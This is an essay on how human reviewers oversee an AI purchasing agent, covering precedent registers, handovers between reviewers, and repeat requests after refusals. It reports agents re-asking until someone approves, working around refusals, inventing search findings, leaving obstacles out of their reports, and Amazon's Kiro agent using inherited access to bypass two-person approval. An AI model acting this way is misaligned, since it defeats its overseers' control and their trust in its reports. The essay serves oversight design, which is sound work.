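Suppose the third reviewer once accepted a confirming email instead of a call. The search shows that approval to the fourth reviewer, who follows it, and three later approvals follow those two. Meanwhile, three other reviewers have each considered the question for themselves and refused. The register now contains five approvals and three refusals, but only one person ever judged that an email was enough. If each entry lists the rulings its author relied on, the software can group the copies under the original and show the reviewer one approval against three refusals. (A later section covers how such chains can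 move a standard.)

Even approvals that nobody copied may be weak evidence of what reviewers think. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of wrong records by reversing a quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases. DeepSeek's decisions shifted toward the errors by 18 percentage points when the errors were placed at random, and by 40 points when they were in the cases that the search ranked highest. The shift was under 10 points when a model first decided each retrieved case again from its facts and its answer replaced the stored one. However, on the measure that Yao and colleagues had chosen in advance, this check reduced the problem by only 31% to 50%, short of their 70% goal, because the checking model also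 made mistakes.

A review team can't reconsider every ruling in its register, but it can recheck the twenty or so that the search returns most often, because an error in one of those will reach the most reviewers.

### Anchoring on the earlier answer

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement close to the first value seen, even an irrelevant one. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found it in AI models that grade text. They told eight models that a piece of writing was a revision and gave them an earlier score, which was actually drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven then gave lower scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.7 on a five-point scale, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

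In a second test, on a company's own classification data, showing a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgements into wrong ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried a warning to disregard the earlier score. The warning did not reduce the overall effect with one model on one grading task, though it improved accuracy somewhat on the company's data. So if a model helps the reviewer, the company has to leave the last ruling out of what the model reads, because telling the model to ignore it is not a dependable safeguard.

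Unlike a random score, a real ruling carries information. The second reviewer had seen the forged email, so a successor who stays close to that reviewer's ruling is usually right. Anchoring does harm when the earlier ruling was wrong or the facts have changed, and the successor cannot always tell when this has happened.

### Before or after a first view

A common remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see anyone else's. The closest evidence is a study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI advice. The researchers secretly made 30% of the recommendations wrong by one category. Radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36% of cases when they saw it first, and changed a correct reading to match it in 34% when they saw it after making their own reading.

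The two rates measure slightly different errors, and with 180 cases in each condition, the 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. Still, the results don't show that a first reading gives much protection. Showing where on the image the AI had found its evidence helped far more, cutting both rates to about 17%. Although a past ruling is not AI advice, this result is a reason to display the ruling's facts and grounds beside its outcome, so the reviewer can see whether they fit the new request.

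Showing precedents first is quicker and helps reviewers know what to look for. A reviewer who hasn't read the telephone rule, for example, may never think to ask which number the caller used. But nobody finds out what the reviewer would have decided alone, so a mistaken ruling can pass from one reviewer to the next without any visible disagreement.

Showing precedents after reviewers record their first view preserves that information. Each first view works like one case in a blind repeat test, and if several in a row contradict the same entry, that is a reason to re-examine it. But this order takes longer, and reviewers may defend the answer they have already written down against a better-informed past ruling. The software must also hold the action until the reviewer has seen the precedents, or the payment may go out based on the first view alone.

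The two orders can be combined. Reviewers should see binding rules before recording a first view, because they must telephone when a rule requires it, whatever they think of the rule. They can see advisory precedents afterwards for large or unusual payments, and for a random tenth of the rest. A reviewer who handles 40 routine requests a day would record about four first views on them daily, or roughly 250 in a three-month posting. Where an earlier ruling exists on the same point, the company could compare it with the first view to keep a running estimate of its contradiction rate.

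### The food inspectors' trial

Reviewers can also compare their initial judgments with each other. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial among food safety inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding county. Half the staff spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. Both inspectors scored the same conditions separately, then discussed their differences. The department used those differences to choose topics for weekly meetings and to write guidance. The other half worked as before.

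The pairs disagreed in 60% of inspections. In one restaurant, two inspectors watched someone make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both halves had carried out alone. Peer review raised the number of violations they recorded by 17% to 19%. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite anything, so the differences between inspectors narrowed.

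More citations don't necessarily mean more accurate ones. The trial also combined joint visits, discussion, training and new guidance, so we can't tell which of them worked, and no one searched a register of past decisions. But it measured officials doing their real jobs, as only the Wikipedia study did among the experiments with precedents. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that substantial differences between inspectors remained, and that the county made peer review permanent for all of them, monthly or every two months.

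The purchasing agent's company could copy this with little effort. Once a month, two reviewers would rule separately on the same ten requests, compare their answers, and only then check the register. If they both find the telephone rule but disagree about whether a number from last month's letter counts as one "we already held", the entry needs rewriting.

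## Handing over from one reviewer to the next

Two reviewers disagree about last month's letter, and each knows what the other thinks. Nobody has ruled on the question, so the register has no entry for it. The seventh reviewer, who takes over at the end of the agent's eighteenth month, will hear of the disagreement only if someone mentions it.

The sixth reviewer also knows things that aren't rulings. One payment is waiting for the warehouse to recount a delivery. The agent keeps asking whether a confirming email will do instead of a telephone call. The date is written in the same unusual way in two letters that came through the supplier website, from Harrow Tools and Brandt Supplies, which might mean one person wrote both. That is too little to justify a refusal, so it isn't recorded in the register.

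Experienced reviewers also know where to look. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly first, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. Its answer happened to fall within the permitted range, so it would have passed if the team had checked only the output. The lead researcher found the fault by reviewing the method. In another task, the same researcher first checks that the plotted movements of a fly's left and right legs alternate, because if they don't, something has already gone wrong. A successor with only a list of passes and failures wouldn't know to make either check.

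Passi and Singh describe human oversight of AI as partly a problem of communication between people, though they didn't study one reviewer replacing another. The evidence on handovers comes from hospitals and heavy industry.

### Structured handover between doctors

Replacing the person in charge may be risky in itself. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, a review of earlier studies, found more harm to patients when one anaesthetist took over from another during an operation. All the studies were observational, and most recorded that the anaesthetist had changed but not what the two told each other.

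The best-known method for improving that conversation is I-PASS, an acronym for five things to cover for each patient: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. Contingency planning means saying what might go wrong and what to do about it. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions. Before I-PASS, doctors often covered the first three parts but rarely the last two.

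*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports the original multicentre study, in children's wards at nine North American hospitals. Each hospital counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23%), and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 (30%). Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that staff were simply recording fewer incidents. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

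The study had no control group, so other improvements at the hospitals may explain part of the fall in errors. The nurses who searched for errors also knew whether I-PASS had started, although the doctors who classified the incidents did not. One hospital, where errors fell from 54 to 30 per 100 admissions, had a large influence on the result. Errors fell by about 17% in the other eight combined. Three hospitals had no significant reduction, even though their handovers had improved too.

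*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to 32 hospitals, including adult wards. Observers rated the incoming doctor's restatement as very good or excellent in 83% of handovers, up from 31%. Doctors in training reported 47% less harm from poor handovers. This figure is weaker evidence than the original study's, because it relies on the doctors' own reports, only 59% of the surveys came back, and everyone knew when the programme had begun. Several of the researchers also hold shares in a company that trains hospitals in I-PASS.

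Two randomised trials found no benefit to patients. Both introduced the method in one intensive care unit after another, in random order, so that each unit supplied results from before and after the change. In *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* (2018), Parent, LaGrone and colleagues found that how often clinicians felt unprepared because of a poor handover fell from 10% to 7%, but patients' length of stay and time on a ventilator didn't change. In a trial in six Argentine children's units, staff followed I-PASS well, yet the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 patient-days both before and after. Given its margin of error, the trial could not rule out a fall of about a quarter.

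Intensive care staff watch their patients closely and may catch a handover mistake before it does harm, so the method could still help elsewhere. The wider literature doesn't settle the question. *Daily handover in surgery*, a systematic review, found 41 studies, of which 93% only compared results before and after a change. Structured handover with training clearly improves what people tell each other, but a company shouldn't count on it to prevent losses. The company also shouldn't expect a form alone to achieve what I-PASS did, because the hospitals also trained their doctors, observed them and gave them feedback. The sixth reviewer is also leaving the job, while most of those doctors would be back for another shift.

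### The Buncefield explosion

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in southern England, and its vapour exploded. *Buncefield*, the account by the regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), reports that the disaster injured more than 40 people and the fire lasted five days. The tank's gauge had stuck at 3:05 a.m., so the control-room alarms that relied on it never sounded. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed.

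*Shift Handover After Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013) describes how supervisors handed over between shifts at the Buncefield fuel depot, which Wilkinson had examined for the official investigation. The supervisors met face to face and kept a log, but nobody had decided what information they needed to pass on. Their handovers concentrated on the pipeline that one of the depot's owners ran itself and gave less attention to two that another company ran. When time was short, they told each other things instead of writing them down. By the night of the explosion, everyone in the control room had the same mistaken idea of which pipeline was filling which tank. The petrol that overflowed had come through one of the two pipelines that had received less attention.

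A working gauge or switch would probably have prevented the overflow whatever the supervisors believed, so the handovers were only a contributing cause. A handover led more directly to the 1988 disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Human Factors 101 recounts that the incoming shift didn't know someone had removed a safety valve, and took the actions that started the disaster. There, too, the lead operator decided what to mention at the handover.

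### A handover procedure for agent review

The purchasing agent's reviewers could easily spend their handover on whichever supplier has complained most that week, so they need a fixed list. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides a handover into preparation by the outgoing person, an exchange between the two, and checking by the incoming person. For reviewers of an agent, that might work as follows:

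1. In the final week, the outgoing reviewer avoids granting new standing approvals, because they won't be there to see how the agent uses them.
2. Software lists the open requests, the past month's refusals, the conditions still in force, and the standing approvals that will lapse in the coming month. It copies the wording from the register.
3. The outgoing reviewer adds known disagreements among reviewers, questions the agent keeps raising, and any doubts.
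4. The two meet for about half an hour with the register open, while the agent's non-urgent requests wait.
5. The incoming reviewer restates each item in their own words, and the outgoing reviewer corrects any mistakes.
6. During the first week, the incoming reviewer checks the page against the register and telephones the outgoing reviewer about anything unclear.

Restating a rule matters because a listener can nod after only half understanding it. If the seventh reviewer says only that someone must ring Harrow Tools before paying, the sixth can add which number to use.

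Some handovers need more time. Wilkinson and Lardner's list of risky handovers includes those from experienced to inexperienced staff and those made while a safety system is out of action. For the purchasing agent, examples would be a handover to someone who has never reviewed an agent, or one made in a week when finance can't get at its telephone records.

### A one-page handover

The sixth reviewer's page might look like this, with numbers that refer to register entries:

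| Item | Sixth reviewer to seventh, end of month 18 |
|---|---|
| Most urgent | Harrow Tools' new bank account. See 318 below. |
| Open requests | Brandt Supplies, invoice 2914, $4,400. The delivery looked short. The warehouse recounts on Thursday. Pay only for what arrived. |
| Recent refusals | 318: Harrow Tools, $3,900 into a new account. Nobody answers on the old number. Only a call on that number changes the answer. If the line is dead, ask the head of finance. |
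| Conditions in force | 42: "Before we pay into a new account, finance rings a number we already held." Its yearly review is overdue. Follow it meanwhile. |
| Standing approvals about to lapse | 207: the agent may pay matched invoices under $500 into known accounts. Ends on the 14th. The agent gets a new model on the 10th, so check some of its work before renewing. |
| Disagreements | Does a number from last month's letter count as one "we already held"? I say no, the fifth reviewer says yes. The head of finance will decide. Don't rely on such a number until then. |
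| Questions the agent keeps raising | Will a confirming email do instead of a call? No. See 42. |
| Doubts | The Harrow and Brandt letters on the supplier website write the date in the same odd way. It may mean nothing. |
| If this happens | If another letter has that date style, hold the request and tell the head of finance. If "Harrow" rings to complain, ring back on the old number. |
| Restated by the seventh reviewer | For any new account, I ring the number we had before the letter came. I don't renew 207 until I've checked the new model's work. |

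The row for doubts is the easiest to leave out, because people dislike signing their name to a suspicion they can't support. Labelling the suspicion as a doubt lets the next reviewer watch for a third letter without treating Brandt Supplies as a fraudster.

### Who prepares the briefing

The agent could draft all of this in seconds, and a newcomer would have good reason to let it, because the full logs can be long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question, producing a 7,230-word log. Few people would read such a log for every decision in a three-month posting. But a newcomer who relies on the agent's summary learns the history as the agent presents it, and agents sometimes leave obstacles out of reports on their own work.

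Wilkinson and Lardner warn that when the same two people keep handing over to each other, a misunderstanding can persist because nobody challenges it. An agent that briefs every new reviewer could repeat the same mistake to each one.

Hospitals already use AI for similar summaries. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. Most comments were positive, but the physicians often reported inaccuracies, more often missing or confusing information than invented facts. One summary described a patient's heart-valve disease as severe when the record said moderate. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwanese hospitals that drafts handover notes for nurses to correct and confirm. During testing, the model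 sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded, so the developers stopped using it for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly.

A company can divide the work in the same way. Ordinary software copies the rulings from the register, and the outgoing reviewer writes down the disagreements and doubts. The agent drafts a longer account of the posting as background, citing an entry number for each statement.

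The incoming reviewer then checks a sample of that account. The software should draw the sample from the register, because a sample drawn from the account can't include entries the agent left out. The reviewer looks for each sampled entry in the account and compares the wording. Suppose 60 entries from the posting still matter, and the agent has omitted or distorted six of them. A random sample of ten has a 68% chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of 20 has a 92% chance. If only one entry is wrong, a sample of ten has a 17% chance of finding it. Sampling can show that an account has many errors, but it will probably miss a single crucial omission, so the refusals and conditions on the page need to come straight from the register.

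### When a reviewer leaves without notice

Reviewers also fall ill, resign suddenly or lose their jobs, and then there is no meeting. Wilkinson and Lardner say that preparation for a handover begins at the start of the shift. For a reviewer on a three-month posting, this means keeping the page up to date from the first week. At any moment, a stranger should be able to find:

- every open request, with what it is waiting for;
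- the exact wording of the conditions in force;
- every standing approval, with its limits and end date;
- the past month's refusals, with the reason for each and what would change the answer;
- the name of a stand-in with authority to decide, and contact details for the previous two reviewers;
- a note of current doubts, no more than a week old.

A well-kept register already contains most of this. The reviewer only has to add the doubts and what each open request is waiting for, which might take ten minutes every Friday. Then, if the reviewer left suddenly, the company would lose at most a week of unwritten knowledge.

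On the day the reviewer leaves, the company should close their account so that nobody can issue approvals in their name. New requests go to the stand-in, and the agent must treat silence as a refusal, as OpenClaw does when nobody answers in time. Suspending every standing approval would leave the stand-in with too many routine invoices to review, so it makes sense to suspend only those that cover large or irreversible actions. If the agent reports that the departed reviewer agreed to something, the stand-in should check the register and the platform's log. If neither records the agreement, the stand-in decides the request as a new one.

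Nobody appears to have tested whether this minimum is enough, but a company can rehearse an unplanned departure with little effort by giving a colleague from another team only the written material and ten of last week's requests, with the rulings removed. The colleague decides each request and notes what they had to guess. If they would have paid Brandt Supplies in full because the page didn't mention that the warehouse was recounting the delivery, the reviewer can add that to the page.

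## Answering an agent that reopens a settled question

The sixth reviewer's handover page warns that the agent keeps asking whether a confirming email will do instead of a telephone call. Suppose any one reviewer would say yes with a probability p of 0.1. If the agent asks n reviewers in turn and each decides independently, they all refuse with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one approval is

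1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten reviewers this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With three-month postings, the company has ten reviewers in two and a half years.

Permission systems tend to keep approvals and lose refusals, so one approval can outweigh nine refusals. An agent that keeps asking in such a system will eventually get a yes, even from cautious reviewers, as long as each has some chance of agreeing.

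### When reviewers think alike

Ten people from one finance department aren't independent, because they share a policy, training and probably some opinions about suppliers. If they all thought exactly alike, asking ten would be the same as asking one, and the chance of an approval would stay at 10%. The table shows two cases in between.

| Reviewers asked | Independent | Partly shared views | Earlier refusals on show |
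|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 22% | 15% |
| 6 | 47% | 34% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 68% | 50% |

To model partly shared views, I assume that for nine out of ten questions of this kind, 5% of reviewers would approve, and for the tenth, 55% would. The average is still 10%, but a few refusals now suggest that most reviewers would reject the question. The last column assumes that each later reviewer sees the earlier refusals, follows them 70% of the time, and otherwise decides independently. With these invented figures, showing refusals halves the chance that at least one of ten reviewers approves, but that chance is still nearly one in three.

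Repetition can also wear reviewers down, which pushes the figure back up. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 34% of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default.

### Repeat requests without bad intent

An agent can reopen a settled question without looking for a lenient reviewer. Many agents retry failed steps, and they may handle a refusal the same way. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, has a setting for how the agent responds to a refusal. The agent can ask the user for the missing permission or suggest a workaround, but in the loosest mode it retries the action until the permissions are set automatically.

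Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured retries in simulated customer-service work. A program checked every action by five Qwen models and blocked those that broke written rules. When it gave no reason, the models made 983 blocked attempts at 620 different actions. When it named the broken rule and hinted at what to do, they made 719 attempts at 526 actions. The number of blocked actions the models later completed properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 34 to 48. Refusals with reasons therefore led to fewer repeats and more legitimate successes, though a program issued the refusals and all the models came from one family.

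Agents sometimes ask again after the user has already said yes. In one part of Pochampally's study, after the user had approved sending a message, a Claude model asked again in 5 of 15 episodes and a GPT-OSS model did so in 9 of 15, although asking again had no benefit.

A refusal can also lead an agent to invent grounds for going ahead. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents whose search tool refused to return results for questions they could not otherwise support. One agent, Search-R1, almost never gave up. It searched more often before answering, and in 72% of the episodes where it answered wrongly, it reported a finding in its reasoning that it had never seen. If the purchasing agent says something has changed since the last refusal, the reviewer needs evidence from a source other than the agent.

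The wording of the refusal mattered for two other agents in the same study. They declined to answer about 80% of the time after a bare refusal, 84% after an explanation and 93% after a direct instruction, but only 29% after a soft warning. "I'd rather not for now" is therefore a poor way to refuse a payment. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of companion and assistant agents, describes a similar problem with "maybe later", which a model may misread as a lasting refusal or as permission to try again soon. In some of those systems, the agent pauses only briefly after a refusal before trying again.

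### What agents do after a person refuses

Pochampally's test of standing policies also included refusals. When a model asked permission for an action, such as permanently deleting a report, the user said no and the conversation continued. In 268 valid episodes across five model families, no model took the refused action. A program confirmed this from the final state of the files, calendars and messages, so the result doesn't depend on what the models said they had done. The 95% upper bound on the rate of taking a refused action is 1.4% for all the models together, but 6.6% for any one family, which had only about 54 episodes. Some of the message tasks left out text the model needed to act, which makes those refusals a weaker test.

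*Let the Agent Do It?* describes a case from one of its 18 interviews, in which a practitioner was fixing a bug with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After the practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The practitioner thought it had worked around the refusals but couldn't tell whether its new approach respected them. The study points out that agents normally look for another route, and that users often want them to.

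The two findings are compatible because they concern different behaviour. Pochampally checked whether the agent did the exact thing the user had refused, while the practitioner complained that an agent reached the same goal by other means. One recollection also isn't enough to establish how often this happens, and a long debugging session gives an agent more opportunities to find another route than a short test does.

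After a refusal, some other routes to the same aim are legitimate. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, an agent couldn't request payment of a bill that wasn't yet overdue, so it requested payment of the customer's overdue bill instead, and succeeded. A reviewer should therefore make clear whether a refusal covers one action or the whole aim. If the seventh reviewer tells the purchasing agent only "don't pay this Harrow Tools invoice", the agent might create a second supplier record with the new account and pay through that. "Send no money to this account, by any route, until someone confirms it on the old number" rules that out.

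Neither study tested what happens when a different reviewer takes over. An agent could obey every refusal for the rest of a conversation, then repeat a refused request to the next reviewer three months later. That agent would score perfectly on Pochampally's test and still have the 65% chance of approval given at the start of this section.

### Judges who share a case

Courts have this problem whenever one judge takes over a case from another. A doctrine called law of the case says that a court's ruling on an issue normally governs the rest of that case. According to Wiggin and Dana (2019), a US law firm, a judge should depart from an earlier ruling by a judge of the same level only for cogent and compelling reasons. A judge has much less freedom to depart from a higher court's ruling.

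North Carolina is a particularly close parallel because its superior court judges rotate regularly. *One Trial Judge Overruling Another* (Crowell, 2008) explains that a trial judge there generally can't change a colleague's ruling on a point of law. A judge can change a discretionary ruling, but only if the party asking proves that circumstances have changed substantially. The rule saves courts from hearing the same argument repeatedly, protects relations between judges, and prevents "judge shopping", in which a party waits for a judge who is more likely to agree.

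Crowell's cases show what does not count as a change. In one, a judge refused prosecutors' request to bring in jurors from another county, and six months later a different judge granted it. The state's supreme court held that the later judge should not have acted, because the new sworn statements repeated the old evidence and the passage of time alone changed nothing. In another, a judge excluded heroin that police had found without a warrant. The prosecutors persuaded a second judge to admit it by arguing that the police would have found it anyway. The supreme court rejected the second judge's ruling too, partly because the prosecutors could have made that argument the first time.

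A request to reopen succeeded on different facts in a case about a defective seat belt. One judge had refused to let the car dealer argue that the claim was brought too late, but another judge later allowed the manufacturer to use the same defence. The supreme court held that this was a relevant change, so the second judge could have reconsidered the dealer's request.

Putting a settled question in a new form is not a reason to reopen it. *One Trial Judge Overruling Another* (Crowell, 2015), an updated bulletin, lists cases in which a judge could not decide the same legal issue again even though it came up in a different kind of motion or a motion from a different party. Pennsylvania's supreme court took a similar position in *Ivy Hill Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v. Department of Human Services* in February 2024. According to the law firm Marshall Dennehey's account of the case, *Pennsylvania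 Supreme Court rules that procedural posture of case is irrelevant*, a judge must follow a colleague's ruling unless the law or the facts have changed, or the ruling was clearly wrong and following it would cause a manifest injustice.

Other rules control who hears the request. In California, a party that wants a judge to reconsider an order has ten days to apply to the same judge or court, according to Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1008*. The party must state under oath what it asked for before, when, which judge decided, what the decision was, and what is new. The Supreme Court of California adds that a party renewing an old request must also satisfactorily explain why it didn't present the new material earlier. FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure* records that no judge may consider a request that doesn't follow section 1008.

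The US surveillance court has an even firmer rule. Its statute, published in govinfo's *Title 50*, bars a judge from hearing an application that another judge of the court has refused, except when all the judges sit together. The judge who refuses must give written reasons, and the government can appeal the refusal to a separate court of three judges.

### Disclosing earlier refusals

These rules work only if the judge knows about the earlier ruling. American lawyers have a professional duty to tell a court about binding legal authority that directly contradicts their client's position, if the other side hasn't mentioned it. At a hearing where the other side is absent, they must disclose all material facts, including unfavourable ones. The purchasing agent's requests are like those hearings, because nobody is there to argue against the payment.

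Wiretap law applies the same idea to earlier requests. The federal statute, as govinfo publishes it, requires an application to describe all known earlier applications involving the same people or places, and what the judge did with each. In OpenJurist's *501 F2d 833 United States v. A Bellosi*, a 1974 case about an application that left out an earlier one, the government argued that Congress included this requirement solely to stop officials going from judge to judge until one approved.

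Legal rules against judge shopping show what experienced institutions thought necessary, but not how much of it the rules prevent. Unlike a court, a company reviewing an agent has no opposing lawyer to point out omissions, so the register has to supply the earlier refusals.

### A list of settled questions

Wikipedia's volunteer editors use a lighter method. They keep a page of "perennial proposals", ideas that people often suggest and the community has repeatedly rejected, such as requiring everyone to register before editing. The page gives the reasons for each rejection. Anyone may make a proposal again, but the editors ask them to address the earlier objections.

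The purchasing agent's reviewers could keep a similar list, adding a question once they have refused it twice. An entry might read: "Can an email replace the telephone call? No, because anyone can imitate an email. See 42. A way to confirm the account without relying on whoever sent the request would be a reason to ask again." The agent would read the list before asking, and a reviewer could answer a repeat request by citing the entry.

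This takes a few minutes a month and is enough for questions where a mistake would do little harm. It won't stop an agent that ignores the list or words its question differently. Counting the repeats is also useful, because a rule the agent asks about twelve times in a month may be badly worded or may be holding up a lot of ordinary work.

### A procedure for reopening

Payments to new accounts need something firmer, which a company can assemble from the court rules:

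1. Software outside the agent compares each request with the register, using the indexes by type of action and by reason. A request still counts as a match if the agent rewords it or applies it to another supplier.
2. The software attaches every earlier ruling on the question, including refusals, with its number, date, reviewer and reason.
3. The agent states what is new since the last ruling and why nobody raised it then, and attaches evidence that it didn't write itself.
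4. If the agent gives nothing new, the software returns the last refusal with its reason and what would change the answer. The register counts the attempt, but no reviewer has to deal with it.
5. If the agent does offer something new, the current reviewer checks that it is genuine and bears on the reason for the ruling. This reviewer can reject the request or pass it on, but can't approve it.
6. A request that passes goes to the reviewer who made the ruling. If that person has left, or the request would change a standing rule, it goes to a panel of three that includes someone with authority over the rule.
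7. The earlier ruling stays in force until they decide, and the register links the new decision to the old one.

An approval should cover only the request in front of the panel unless the panel expressly changes the rule. Sankar and colleagues' system applies this strictly. Each customer confirmation covers one exact action and works only once. Under this limit, finding one lenient reviewer helps an agent much less, because one approval no longer settles every later case.

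The original reviewer knows the reason for the ruling but may defend it out of pride when asked to reconsider. Sending the request to a panel reduces this risk but takes more time, so it makes sense to reserve the panel for standing rules and for rulings whose original reviewer has left.

Questions about what a ruling means shouldn't go through all this. Crowell describes a case in which a judge had ordered the disclosure of financial records without specifying where people could examine them or whether copies would do. A colleague was free to fill in those details. Whether a telephone number from last month's letter counts as one "we already held" is the same kind of question, and the head of finance can simply answer it. (Reviewers may also want to overrule an old decision on their own initiative, which the next section covers.)

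### Two attempts to reopen the telephone rule

In month 19, Harrow Tools emails to complain about its unpaid $3,900 and to confirm the new bank account in writing. The agent asks the seventh reviewer to accept the email so the supplier doesn't have to wait any longer. The software recognises a payment to a new account and attaches the telephone rule (entry 42), the earlier refusal to pay Harrow Tools (entry 318) and the earlier refusals to accept an email.

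The agent lists two new facts, the email and the complaint, but neither bears on the reason for the rule. Anyone who forged the letter could also write the email, so it adds as little as the repeated statements in the North Carolina jury case. The complaint doesn't change the ruling because the company had already accepted some delay. The seventh reviewer answers: "Refused. See 42 and 318. An email can't confirm an account. Don't ask again about this invoice unless someone has reached Harrow Tools on the old number, or the head of finance has decided what to do about a dead line."

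In month 20, the company's bank introduces a service that checks an account's ownership with the receiving bank. The agent proposes using it instead of a telephone call and attaches the bank's announcement. The service didn't exist when the second reviewer made the ruling. It is also directly relevant to the reason for that ruling, because the answer comes from a bank and not from whoever sent the request.

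This would change a standing rule, so the seventh reviewer passes it to a panel with the head of finance and the second reviewer, who now works in another department. The second reviewer suggests checking the account from the forged Calder Pumps email, and the service reports that it belongs to a private individual. That is encouraging, but a more careful forger could open an account in a company name almost identical to the supplier's. The panel allows the bank check to replace the call for payments under $1,000 for six months and keeps the call for everything else, though a different panel might reasonably have refused the change.

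### When the refusal was a mistake

The main objection to barring repeat requests is that some refusals are wrong. The agent may have noticed something the reviewer missed, and the bar would then stop it from saying so and make a bad ruling last longer. North Carolina partly accepts this drawback. Crowell describes a divorce case in which a judge wrongly refused to let the wife amend her answer, and an appeals court held that another judge on the same court still had no power to decide the issue the other way. The wife could appeal, but a company that copied the bar without providing an appeal would leave nobody to correct a wrong refusal.

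A rough calculation shows why one appeal is worth having and unlimited repeats are not. Take 100 borderline requests, half of which deserve approval. Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of the deserving ones and 10% of the others. After one review, there are 10 mistaken refusals and 45 correct ones. The table shows what happens if the agent can challenge all 55, with everyone deciding independently:

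| What follows the refusal | Mistaken refusals corrected, of 10 | Correct refusals overturned, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One more reviewer | 8 | 4 or 5 |
| A panel of three, by majority | 9 | About 1 |
| Up to nine more reviewers, until one approves | 10 | About 28 |

The panel does better than one more reviewer on both counts, because a careless approval goes through only if a second person makes the same mistake. Continuing to ask corrects one more refusal than the panel does, but it also produces about 27 more bad approvals. Real panels will do somewhat worse, since colleagues share blind spots. The comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, although a mistaken refusal may delay a payment by a few days and a mistaken approval could cost the company $18,400.

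The procedure therefore needs one exception. Once per ruling, the agent can claim without any new fact that the ruling was clearly wrong, and the claim goes straight to the panel. The agent has to identify the error, such as a document the reviewer overlooked or a policy the ruling contradicts. This exception is close to Pennsylvania's third ground, but a company could drop the requirement of manifest injustice because the agent gets only one attempt.

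An agent that still disagrees can record its reasons in the register as an opinion, without asking anyone to approve a payment. Each month, the head of finance could read these opinions and ten randomly chosen requests that the software returned automatically. If one of the ten contained a relevant new fact, the software returned it by mistake, and the panel should hear it.

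## Deciding when a ruling expires, is overruled or is deleted

The panel's permission to use the bank check ends after six months, but many other rulings on the purchasing agent have no end date. If its reviewers grant two standing approvals a month and never withdraw any, the agent will have 36 after 18 months. Some will depend on conditions that have since changed, such as the accuracy of a model the company has replaced, but all 36 will still authorise payments.

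Old refusals cause the opposite problem. Suppose the first reviewer refused to let the agent merge duplicate supplier records because its software sometimes merged the wrong ones. The software vendor fixed the fault two months later, but the refusal is still in the register, so staff still merge the records by hand. Because the agent never does the task, it produces no evidence that it could now do it safely.

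### Permissions that outlast their purpose

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested how five commercial agents handled permissions after a user had granted them. One was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work on a desktop computer. They found no way within the app to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. An on-screen warning suggested that starting a new task would end the permission. The new task did start without it, but the old task stayed in the app's history and still had access to the folder if the user restarted it. As far as they could tell, the only permanent remedies were to block access through the operating system, where possible, or to uninstall the app.

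The test covered one product at one time, and Anthropic may have changed it since. But research prototypes have a similar gap. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two of those allowed it only between sessions, and a persistent agent's sessions may be very long.

Permissions that spread beyond their purpose also appear in reports of real harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. In 44 of the incidents (6%), permissions or decisions delegated for one purpose extended into other activities. Agents that mostly worked on their own accounted for 28 of the 44. The databases contain only incidents that became public, so the 6% doesn't show how often deployed agents fail this way.

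In one of the 44, from December 2025, Amazon assigned its Kiro coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in, which took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. An end date might not have helped, because the engineer's access was apparently still valid. The approval needed to specify who could use it. The category therefore includes permissions that pass to the wrong party as well as those that last too long, and expiry addresses only the second problem.

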